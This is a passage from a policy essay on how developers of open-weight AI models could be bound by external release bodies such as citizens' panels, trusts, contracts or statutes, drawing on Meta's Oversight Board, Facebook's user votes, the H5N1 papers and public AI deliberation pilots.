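| Is there a high level of uncertainty? | Yes. Laboratory tests give only a rough idea of what attackers would achieve | Higher |
| Would a broad range of perspectives help? | Yes. A hospital, a small software company and a safety researcher would weigh the losses differently | Higher |
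| Is outside oversight limited? | Yes. American law leaves the choice with the developer | Higher |
| Is there serious disagreement inside the company? | Yes | Higher |
| Does the decision involve complex interdependencies? | Partly. Publication affects security work, customer contracts and plans for the next model | Lower |
| Does it call for an emergency response? | Not at present | Lower, if an emergency arose |
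| Is time short? | Yes, because of the competitor | Either |
| Do experts lack a clear consensus? | Yes | Either |
| Would sharing this decision be new? | Yes | Either |

Distrust of the developer is another reason to choose a higher level. If critics would suspect the company's motives whatever it decided, even a careful internal decision would do little to reassure them. The AI & Democracy Foundation considers deliberation especially valuable where the people in power have dangerous conflicts of interest. In the sample case, the developer might publish the model to undercut a rival or withhold it to protect sales, and outsiders would struggle to tell either motive from a concern for safety.

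Technical interdependence, by contrast, is a reason to leave the choice to the developer, because a panel sees only one part of a larger plan. Suppose the panel allowed publication on condition that the developer first warned the makers of vulnerable software. The developer's engineers might know that the warnings would take three months, or that an update planned for next week would make them out of date. This is a good reason to let the developer explain the practical consequences before the panel decides. It is a weaker reason to leave the whole choice to the developer, because if the panel simply refuses publication, the developer can easily comply.

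Emergencies usually favour a lower level, since a panel can't meet overnight. But before a model is published, waiting is almost always a safe temporary response. If testers found on a Friday that the sample model could break into a widely used banking program, one official could suspend the release and the panel could review the suspension the following week. Emergencies are therefore a weaker argument against a release body than against, say, a panel in charge of a live service.

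Time pressure can count for or against a higher level, because an L4 process can regularly work to fixed deadlines, while some more elaborate processes would take too long. Expert disagreement about how much risk is acceptable favours a higher level, but more testing would help more than a vote if experts disagree about what the model can do.

On balance, the sample release supports L4, with the body's remit limited to a binding power to refuse or delay publication of models above a stated threshold.

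One weakness of the tool is that several of its questions concern the company's advantage, such as whether sharing power would reduce criticism or lead to friendlier regulation. A company could reasonably want to know this, but it means two equally dangerous models could receive different results because one developer had a worse reputation. Regulators and campaigners should give far more weight to the questions about effects on outsiders than to those about public relations.

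### Ways to bind a developer

According to the AI & Democracy Foundation, the essential parts of democracy include legal, organisational and possibly technical structures that tie decisions to a legitimate process. For open weights, all of these structures have to work before the upload, so any binding agreement needs a notice period, perhaps 30 days, between the developer's announcement and the release.

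#### Contract

In a contract with the release body, the developer could promise not to publish certain models without approval. If the developer announced that it would publish one anyway, the body could ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the release. Compensation would be a poor substitute, because the body would lose little and the victims of an attack using the model would not be parties to the contract. The contract could set a large payment for any breach, but English and American courts may refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty.

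The developer's simplest way out of the contract is to persuade the other party to cancel or change it, which may be easy if the developer also funds that party. The developer could also transfer the model to a subsidiary or buyer that never signed. A careful contract would cover affiliates, require anyone who receives the weights to accept the same terms, and let an independent organisation sue if the release body will not.

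Company law can also prevent a contract from binding a company to a release body's decisions. In 2024 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ruled against an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for a long list of decisions. The court found that the agreement took away the directors' powers. The state legislature soon changed the law to let companies make such agreements with their shareholders. A release body that relied on a contract with a Delaware company might therefore want to own at least one share in it.

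#### Charter and bylaws

A company's charter is its founding legal document, and its bylaws are more detailed internal rules. In Delaware the directors can often change the bylaws alone, so a bylaw is a weak restraint on a board that wants to publish a model. Changing the charter normally requires the shareholders' approval as well. A charter clause could forbid publishing a covered model without the consent of the holder of a special share. This would be a narrower version of the golden share that Seger and colleagues proposed.

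The clause would also have to be hard to remove or avoid. If an ordinary majority of shareholders could repeal it, one person with most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, could remove it at will. The holder of the special share would need a veto over repeal, mergers, sales of the model and moves to another jurisdiction. Even then, investors and staff could leave and start a company without the clause, although they could not lawfully take the weights.

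#### A trust or foundation

A trust or foundation could hold the special share, or it could hold the power to appoint directors, as the bodies connected with OpenAI and Anthropic do. The special share suits open weights better because the company would need the holder's consent to release a model. The power to appoint directors could work too slowly, since replacing a board may take weeks and a company can upload a model in hours.

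A trust is more permanent than a committee that management can dissolve, because courts can hold trustees to the trust's purpose. But a trust can restrain a company only through the rights and property it holds. If it holds only money for the release body's budget, it can keep the body running but cannot stop a release. A developer could also weaken the trust by appointing sympathetic trustees, giving shareholders the right to amend the trust's powers, or no longer paying for staff who could examine a model properly.

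#### Custody of the weights

Under any of these legal arrangements, the developer could still publish first and argue about it afterwards. Custody would make that physically harder. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that nobody could unlock them without an outside custodian. To guard against one custodian losing or abusing the key, five organisations could each hold a part, with any three able to unlock the weights together.

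Custody works best for a finished model that nobody is using. A developer that sells access to the model needs working weights on its own machines, and its engineers may be able to copy them. Specialised hardware can keep the weights encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The developer would also keep its training data, its code and perhaps earlier versions of the model, and could use these to build a close substitute. Custody would therefore be more useful against a hasty executive or a rogue employee than against a company determined to break its promise.

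#### Statute

A statute is the only one of these means that can bind developers without their consent. It can require approval before publication, authorise a court to stop a release, and impose fines or criminal penalties. A company cannot cancel a statute, but it can lobby for repeal or publish through an affiliate abroad.

In the United States, a statute of this kind would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially hostile to bans on speech before publication, and they have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In 1979 a federal judge did block *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A ban on releasing one developer's weights could likewise become pointless if a competitor published an equivalent model.

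A legislature might also be unable to let a private panel make the final decision, since American courts limit the delegation of government power to private bodies. The legislature could instead require an agency to adopt the panel's ruling unless it published specific reasons for rejecting it. That would be L2 with the agency rather than the developer holding the veto, and it would keep an elected government responsible for the result.

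A developer that wanted a dependable voluntary commitment would probably combine several of these methods. A contract could give outsiders notice and a right to sue, a charter clause could protect the contract from management, and custody could prevent an upload while a court heard the case. Past attempts to share or restrain decisions show which parts are most likely to fail.

### Meta's Oversight Board

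Meta's Oversight Board selected its first cases in October 2020. It makes binding rulings on whether particular posts stay up and non-binding recommendations on policy. Ovadya and colleagues place the rulings at L4 within a very small remit and the recommendations at L1. They rate both below L1 for representation, because Meta did not design the Board to mirror the public.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. For 31 of them, it published only a short summary because Meta had reversed its decision after the Board selected the case. Meta referred only eight cases that year, so the Board's agenda did not depend on the company's referrals. A release body would have far fewer cases, but it should also be able to take cases that the developer would rather avoid.

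The Oversight Board's power to make binding rulings on individual posts seems to have worked. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta kept its promise to honour these rulings. The Board is assessing its own success, but the claim is fairly easy to check, since a user can see whether Meta has restored a post. The promise was also easy to keep, because restoring one post hardly affects Meta's business. Withholding a frontier model's weights, however, could upset a business plan.

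Compliance with the recommendations is harder to measure. The Board's five-year review credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but that figure counts work still in progress and things Meta says it already does. As of August 2025, published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented only 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the total. Meta had declined 46 and omitted or reframed another 26.

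Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a more generous measure, under which the company has committed to implement, or agreed to explore the feasibility of, 80% of 326 recommendations. A developer could report similarly high "compliance" with a release body while still studying most of its advice. The share of recommendations that outsiders can confirm the developer has implemented is a better measure.

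Non-binding advice from the Oversight Board has changed how Meta behaves. The company began labelling AI-made or altered content in May 2024 after the Board recommended it. Meta must also answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, which makes it harder to ignore one quietly. A release body with only advisory power could use the same rule, but the developer would have to answer before releasing the model.

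In January 2025, Zuckerberg began dismantling Meta's American fact-checking operation and relaxing rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. These changes affected far more people than any single post, but the Board could not block them because they were policy. It criticised them in April. A developer could similarly obey every ruling on individual models while raising the danger threshold so that fewer models came before the panel. Binding power over releases would therefore need to cover changes to the threshold.

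Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. The company contributed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, according to an Oversight Board announcement. Accounts of its next pledge, in 2024, conflict. The annual report describes an additional $30 million that would fund the Board through 2027. Paul and Wang (2025), in *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, cite a Board blog post that describes a pledge of at least $35 million a year for three years, while CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports at least $30 million a year. Some of these figures may describe annual spending and others new money.

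The $13 million, announced in May 2026, extended the Board's funding through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta has cut the Board's funding significantly, may end it after 2028 and has been referring fewer cases. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the Board's co-chair, welcomes the money and says that Meta has renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases.

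The two accounts are compatible, since Meta could pay for two more years and still plan to stop. An irrevocable trust prevents Meta from punishing an unwelcome ruling by taking back the Board's money, but it doesn't oblige Meta to provide more. A release body funded the same way could refuse a release and then run out of money while the dangerous model still existed. Its refusal should therefore remain in force if the body closes, until a successor reviews it.

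Some Board members want to advise companies that make generative AI, but Quartz (2026) reports that extending the Board's remit in this way would require changes to its legal documents, and that it is unclear whether Meta would agree.

### Facebook's site-governance votes

Facebook, as Meta was then called, had earlier tried giving power to its users directly. In February 2009 many users objected to new terms of service that appeared to give the company lasting rights over their content. Zuckerberg restored the old terms and promised votes on future changes. Under the rules Facebook adopted, more than 7,000 comments on a proposed change would trigger a vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

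On paper this was close to L4, with an automatic trigger and a binding result. Facebook held three votes. The turnout percentages in the table are approximate because the totals for active users are rounded.

| Vote | Subject | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New terms of service | About 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% in favour | Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | Changes to terms and privacy policy | About 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against | Facebook adopted them anyway |
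| December 2012 | Further changes, including an end to the votes | About 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against | Facebook adopted them and ended the votes |

The best turnout in Facebook's user votes was about one-ninetieth of what the rules required. By December 2012 Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding result needed about 300 million votes. The threshold had a reasonable purpose, since a few hundred thousand motivated users should not necessarily decide for a billion. But it was so high that the company never had to accept a result it disliked.

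Facebook argued that the comment trigger had rewarded the number of comments over their quality. That may well have been true, but the company could have fixed the problem by changing the trigger or polling a random sample of users. Instead it abolished the votes, even though 88% of participants in a vote on the changes had opposed them. Facebook could do this because it had kept control of the rules, including the rule on turnout.

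A panel chosen by lot avoids the turnout problem, since only its members have to attend. A developer could still make the panel's power meaningless through conditions such as requiring near-unanimity for a refusal or reserving the right to declare a ruling infeasible. Before signing, the release body could apply the proposed conditions to past votes by similar panels. If none of those votes would have met them, the developer's promise to be bound by the panel's rulings is worth very little.

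### The bird flu papers

The decisions in both Meta examples were reversible, unlike the release of open weights. A closer parallel is the dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which teams in the Netherlands and the United States submitted to the journals *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. Some experts feared that the details could help someone cause a pandemic. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers.

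In November 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would allow others to repeat the work. The recommendation did not legally bind the authors or the journals, but they held the papers back while governments and scientists discussed what to do.

The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of the American team's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publication of the Dutch team's paper after further clarification. The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published the American team's paper in May, and *Science* published the Dutch team's in June.

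Between the votes, the scientists had revised their papers, and the members had received new information about the risks and benefits. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the withheld details only to the researchers and health authorities who needed them. But one of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the agenda and choice of speakers for the March meeting had favoured publication. If he was right, whoever organised the evidence had considerable influence over an irreversible decision.

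The reversal was possible because the first recommendation had been to withhold. A release body can likewise reconsider its refusals, and should when the evidence changes. It also needs a practical way to share a model with only selected researchers, or it may approve full publication for lack of an alternative.

Only the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop publication. It required Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, to obtain an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The law applied to him because he worked in the Netherlands, regardless of what the American board recommended or where the journal was based. Similarly, a country's statute could apply to a developer's staff and offices there even if the developer planned to upload the weights to a foreign website.

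The American board's advice still delayed publication by about half a year, mainly because two journals controlled the usual route to readers and chose to cooperate. No organization has equivalent control over the distribution of open weights. Hugging Face comes closest, and it could promise not to host a covered model until the release body had finished reviewing it, but the developer could immediately post the files on its own website.

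## Choosing who convenes, who pays and who decides

A contract or statute that makes a developer wait for a release body's decision does not guarantee that the decision will be independent. A developer that has given up its veto may still try to influence the outcome, and so may rivals, chip makers and campaigners. How easily they succeed depends on who fills four roles. The convener commissions the deliberation and sets its remit. The funder pays for it. The operator recruits members, hires facilitators, prepares the materials and runs the sessions. The deciders hear the evidence and reach a conclusion.

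A single non-profit could convene the process, raise the money, run the sessions and choose who decides. That would be quick and cheap, but a developer would need to win over only one organisation.

### How a company could capture each role

#### The question

The convener's main power is to word the question. A convener who asks "Under what conditions should the company publish this model?" assumes that it will publish, while one who asks "Could this model cause harm?" leaves out the benefits. A convener can also keep a subject off the agenda. OpenAI, for example, limited its 2023 grants for democratic experiments to questions about how models should behave (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

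Meta sets the agenda for its Community Forums, public deliberations it holds with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta considers a topic suitable only if its possible solutions affect a whole category of governance and not just one product. A general rule on publishing weights might qualify, but the release of a particular model probably would not.

An automatic trigger prevents a convener from avoiding a case but not from wording it badly. A release body can guard against bad wording by adopting a standard question before anyone knows which model will come first. The permitted answers should include refusing release. Outsiders should be able to object to any change in the wording, and members should be able to add an option the convener left out.

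#### The money

A non-profit that hopes for another grant from a developer has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody asks for a favour. Other sources of funding are scarce. The AI & Democracy Foundation describes the distance between democratic promises and current practice in AI as "in significant part, a funding gap".

The Collective Intelligence Project, which has worked on several of the pilots described below, has funders with opposing interests. Its *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, lists among them Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The project's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Research and Mistral. There is no evidence that any of these organisations bought a result, and having backers with opposing interests is probably better than having a single backer. But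 if a body with these ties had to rule on a Mistral model, the losing side would have obvious grounds for complaint.

In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang (2024) argues that two American public agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, should fund assemblies and their evaluation to keep them independent of corporate interests. Public funding also has risks, because a government may favor its national champion or cut the budget after a decision it dislikes.

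A levy on all large developers might work better. Each would pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, whether or not it had a case pending. The fund would hold several years' money in a trust that the payers could not reclaim, as Meta's Oversight Board does. If no source supplied more than a fifth of the budget, the body could survive losing any one of them. Even under that limit, five AI companies could supply the whole budget and might all prefer lenient decisions, so some of the money should come from outside the industry.

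#### The sessions and the experts

Members who start out knowing little about a subject depend heavily on whoever chooses the witnesses and writes the briefing. Michael Osterholm made essentially this complaint about the bird flu meeting of March 2012. In an industry-wide forum on AI agents in November 2025, outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

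Outside checking is much better than letting the companies check their own material. But some of the checkers also served as expert panellists, and the Collective Intelligence Project was already advising the group of companies behind the forum. A release body could separate these tasks. The developer and its critics could each name some of the witnesses, and the members could call others.

A company can also influence a deliberation through the software used to run it. Weinberg warned in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (May 2026) that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the tools on which large online deliberations depend. Automatic summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold their concern into a general category or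 drop it. Weinberg recommends independent tests of whether such tools preserve dissent, and public investment in open-source alternatives. A release body could also bar models made by the developer or a competitor from moderating or summarising the discussion. With 100 members, human note-takers could manage without a model.

#### The members

People with permanent seats are easy to lobby, and they may hope for a job in the industry later. Members chosen by lot for a single case are harder to lobby, because nobody knows who they will be until the draw. After the draw, the operator can keep their names private until they decide the case, forbid contact with interested parties outside the sessions, and exclude anyone with a substantial financial stake in the developer or its rivals. Outsiders must be able to check that the draw was honest.

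Separating roles matters for intermediaries too. The AI & Democracy Foundation mostly does not act as an operator, but it connects AI companies with possible operators and advises funders on which organisations need money. Organisations that depend on its recommendations may hesitate to criticise a commitment it helped a developer write. Open competition for the operator's contract would reduce this dependence.

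### Experts, stakeholders or citizens

A release body could consist of experts, of people who represent affected groups, or of ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

Experts need the least preparation and are the hardest to mislead about what a test shows. A standing expert committee could probably decide a case within weeks. However, many specialists in frontier AI have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or compete with them, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude much of the available talent. Technical knowledge also can't settle the parts of a decision that depend on values. The experts on the American biosecurity board, for example, split over the Dutch bird flu paper.

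Stakeholder representatives might come from hospitals, small software firms, open-source projects, trade unions and the security services. They know how a release would affect their members and can explain a compromise to them afterwards. This partly answers Farrell's objection that nobody can hold a random panel to account. But somebody has to choose which groups get a seat, and that choice may determine the result. Organised interests, such as AI start-ups with an association that can send a delegate, are also easier to seat than scattered ones, such as the future victims of a cyberattack.

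Citizens chosen by lot have no organisation to please and usually no financial interest in the outcome. If the selection works, they resemble the people the decision will affect. But they start with little knowledge of the subject, need weeks of preparation, and leave the role when the case is over.

These strengths suggest that stakeholders should testify about gains and losses alongside the technical experts, and that the citizens should decide. If a case depends almost entirely on a technical dispute, such as whether a test worked properly, an expert committee should settle it before the citizens meet.

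### How the lottery works

Sortition, or selection by lottery, usually has two stages because nobody can compel people to attend. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, is a typical example.

1. The convener defines the population from which the members will come, for instance everyone over 16 who lives in the country.
2. The operator draws addresses at random and sends invitations. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000.
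3. People who are willing to take part answer a short questionnaire about their age, sex, education, region and so on. About 1,700 did.
4. The operator sets quotas, so that the panel will match the population on each of these traits.
5. A computer searches for panels that meet all the quotas while giving each volunteer as equal a chance as possible. It can prepare, say, 1,000 acceptable panels, and an official can pick one of them in public with numbered balls. Climate Assembly UK selected 110 people.
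6. The operator pays the members and removes practical obstacles. Meta, for example, helps participants in its forums with equipment, internet access and childcare.

Volunteering is the weak point, as about 94% of the invitations in the British case produced no volunteer. Quotas can correct for higher reply rates among older people or graduates, but the people who reply within each group may still think differently from those who don't. Teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 found that participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic participants tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behaved. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reports that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access.

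Climate Assembly UK dealt with part of this problem by adding a quota for how worried people were about climate change. A release body could likewise ask volunteers how they feel about AI and select a panel whose mix of views matches a high-quality national survey.

### How large a panel should be

A random panel can differ from the public by chance. If a share p of the public would favour a release after everyone had studied the case, the share in favour on a panel of n members will vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 55% and n is 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the panel has about a 16% chance, by the normal approximation, of lacking a majority for release. With 500 members, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the chance to about 1%.

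| Informed public's view | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 500 | Panel of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% on one side | 40% | 34% | 19% | 10% |
| 55% on one side | 26% | 16% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% on one side | 10% | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The table gives the chance that a panel's majority disagrees with the majority of the informed public. A panel of 100 is large enough when the public leans clearly one way. When the public is almost evenly divided, even a panel of 1,000 will often side with the minority, though either decision would then disappoint about half the population.

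The calculation assumes that members decide independently, which they don't if they have spent days talking to one another. Meta's forums divide participants into groups of 8 to 10. If one persuasive speaker sways a group, the votes in that group become correlated. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the votes within each group, 500 members are statistically equivalent to about 263 independent ones, and the 1% risk rises to about 5%.

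A larger panel does not correct for a biased pool of volunteers, and can make a wrong result more likely. Suppose 47% of the informed public favours publication, but enthusiasts volunteer more often, so 53% of volunteers favour it. A panel of 100 drawn from these volunteers would wrongly favour publication about 73% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 about 97% of the time. It may therefore be better to spend money on improving recruitment than on adding seats.

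Extra seats are not very expensive. At $20 an hour, paying 100 members for 40 hours costs $80,000 and paying 500 members costs $400,000, not counting facilitators and experts. The bigger drawback of a large assembly is its effect on discussion, since 100 people can question a witness together and get to know one another's reasons, while 500 spend most of their time in separate small groups.

Because publication is irreversible, a body might instead convene two separate panels of 100 and allow a release only if both approved. If 55% of the informed public opposed the release, both panels would wrongly approve it about 2.5% of the time. However, requiring both to approve would also lead to more wrongful refusals. If 55% favoured the release, at least one panel would block it 29% of the time. This arrangement makes sense only for models whose possible harm is much greater than their likely benefit.

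### Whose public counts

People anywhere in the world can download published weights and may suffer from their misuse. A panel drawn from the developer's home country leaves most of these people out. Americans, for example, make up about 4% of the world's population.

A panel could be drawn from the whole world's population. If it had 500 members, allocated in proportion to population, about 90 would come from India, 85 from China and 20 from the United States. The Global Assembly on climate change, held in 2021, showed one way to do this without a worldwide list of addresses. A computer picked 100 places, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery selected one of them. The main obstacles are translation, cost and the lack of any government that would enforce the result.

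Another method is to hold separate panels in several countries. In Meta's 2024 forum, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. This makes discussion easier but leaves open how to combine the answers. If India's panel opposed a release and the other four supported it, a count by country would approve it by 4 to 1, but a count weighted by population would reject it, because India has more than three times as many people as the other four together.

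A national panel can legitimately tell its own government or a domestic developer what informed citizens would accept, but it cannot claim the consent of people in other countries. Its position is somewhat stronger when it refuses a release than when it approves one, because approval exposes foreigners to a new risk they had no chance to reject, while refusal leaves them with the models they already have. Refusal can still hurt them, since a clinic in a poor country may miss out on a free tool it could have run privately, while the country that refused can afford the closed version.

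Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation that would at first reach mainly users of AI services. She defends it by comparing it with early democratic constitutions, which men wrote for men and which later generations kept while correcting the exclusion. That defense works for a text that people can amend, but it is little help to someone who had no say in publishing a dangerous model, since no later and more inclusive panel could recall the model.

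A national panel is probably the practical choice for most releases, because national law can make its decision binding. It should hear witnesses from other countries, particularly poorer ones. For the few models that might cause a global disaster, approval from panels in several countries would be easier to defend, although each added veto makes it more likely that a useful model stays unreleased.

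### What the pilots asked people to do

AI companies, universities and non-profits have tried many of these methods since 2022. The table covers the main pilots. The entries for Meta follow the company's own list, and some other accounts round the figures.

| Pilot | Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on climate content | 2022 | 257 in five countries | What to do about misleading climate content |
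| Meta forum on the metaverse | December 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | Platform owners' responsibility for bullying in virtual worlds |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | About 1,000 in the United States | Principles for a chatbot |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants | 2023 | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | Methods for deciding how AI should behave |
| Meta forum on generative AI | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for how chatbots treat users |
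| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | Reported February 2024 | 40 in the United States | Benefits, harms and responsibility |
| Second Meta forum on generative AI | October 2024 | 887 in five countries | Personalised and human-like AI agents |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | Reported August 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Which of several answers a model should give |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
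| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | How people want to use AI agents |
| Meta forum on wearables | November 2025 | 550 in India and the United States | Privacy, and who should set the rules |
| Global Dialogues | 2025 | Over 10,000 in more than 70 countries, over six rounds | Hopes, fears and priorities for AI |

At a Meta forum, participants study prepared material, talk in small groups on an AI-moderated platform, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The US Public Assembly was closer to a traditional citizens' assembly. Its 40 randomly selected members, from 21 states, met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists.

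Collective Constitutional AI was mainly an online vote on what to include in a constitution, the written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Participants proposed more than 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast about 38,000 votes on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand into principles, and then trained and tested a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did the rewriting together.

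In OpenAI's study *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, without any deliberation. OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI reports that the participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

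### How well people deliberated

The pilots support the view that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly. Zhang reports that members of the US Public Assembly recognised trade-offs, for instance between better diagnosis and the risk of discriminating against some patients, and that they debated respectfully despite political differences. By the end, nearly all said they could explain what AI is and does. But they were rating their own basic understanding, and judging whether malicious fine-tuning has made a model dangerous requires considerably more.

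Participants can also find common ground on divisive subjects. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants, including on vaccine information, that each won over 72% support within each group of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict which questions an assistant could answer. Some members of a release panel would probably object as strongly to restricting open models, and no wording would persuade them.

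Many of the grant teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A panel deciding on a release should therefore have time to reconsider before a vote to publish takes effect.

Deliberation has changed opinions about AI in the companies' favour. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that most participants in each country at the 2023 forum already thought AI had had a positive effect, and that this view became more common during the discussions. Participants in the 2024 forum used AI tools more afterwards. They may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or the materials may have made the technology look better than it is. A comparison group helps to separate the effect of taking part from that of outside events. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*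 describes a comparison group of 273 people from across the country and 67 from Colorado who did not deliberate. To test the materials, an operator would have to give different groups briefings written by different sides.

Collective Constitutional AI shows the problem with asking people for their views without preparing them. In *Why Most Efforts Towards “Democratic AI” Fall Short*, the Odyssean Institute, a think tank that promotes its own method of combining experts with citizens' panels, points to statements such as "AI should be more convenient" on the original list and blames the organisers for giving participants too little context. Still, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the resulting model performed equally well or even better than the one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and Landemore notes that it was less biased in some areas. So public input need not make a product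 worse. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that the process amounted to majority rule, and a good benchmark score is no evidence that the participants understood the choices.

### How much power they had

On the Democracy Levels, the company pilots were at L1 at most, since the companies remained free to ignore the answers.

OpenAI has been fairly open about how it used the 2025 study. It adopted some of the proposed changes to its Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI made those choices in an internal review, and the researchers did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence on the most important rules. Landemore, who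 advised OpenAI on the 2023 grants, complains that the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from its public exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, about respect for people with disabilities. A small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, consulting outside experts and the model itself. According to Landemore, the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it.

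Meta says its metaverse forum contributed directly to one product change, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that Meta promised after the 2024 forum to disclose more about how it used the results, and that the lab planned calls to tell past participants what had come of their work. Meta's accounts of the 2024 forum and the industry-wide forum, both updated in March 2026, summarise participants' opinions but name no product or policy that changed because of them. Changes may still follow, since Meta says the results can influence decisions over a long period.

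The industry-wide forum brought together Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Participants in both countries favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product. But it gives the public no more power unless the companies promise to act on the results, and these six are not known to have made that promise. The Stanford lab has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

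The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to claiming an effect on releases. It runs the Global Dialogues and Weval, a system that turns public priorities into tests for AI models. It says these tests influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, and it wants such tests to become part of release decisions at several laboratories by 2027. It does not name a release that the tests delayed or changed, and the developers would need to confirm its account of its influence.

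Unlike participants in the companies' pilots, the permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris has a formal route to a decision by a public authority. The city council's rules have provided for the assembly since 2021, and in July 2024 the council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had written. In Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Claudia Chwalisz describes how citizens, politicians and officials worked together to turn 43 of the assembly's ideas into 20 measures. The assembly did not make the final decision, because the council still had to vote on the bill.

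The Odyssean Institute compares OpenAI's programme to market research presented as a public good. The comparison is partly fair for the 2025 study, since rating sample answers is a common way to test a product, but few companies publish their market research data as OpenAI did. Alice Siu, who helps to run the Stanford lab that designs Meta's forums, is also critical, writing in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that "voluntary experiments aren't enough."

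### Public opinion on open release

None of the questions Meta lists for its forums is about publishing model weights. OpenAI's studies dealt with model behaviour, and the US Public Assembly discussed uses of AI such as face recognition and health care. These pilots therefore do not show whether an informed public would favour open release.

Participants in several forums wanted transparency and more control for users, but we can't infer from these general findings whether they would support open release. Open weights give users a lot of control, but they also remove the developer's means of stopping abuse. Distrust of companies is just as ambiguous. The Odyssean Institute cites 2024 polls in which most American adults had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. Someone with that view might want to stop the companies from publishing powerful models,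 or might want the weights made public so that the companies no longer control them.

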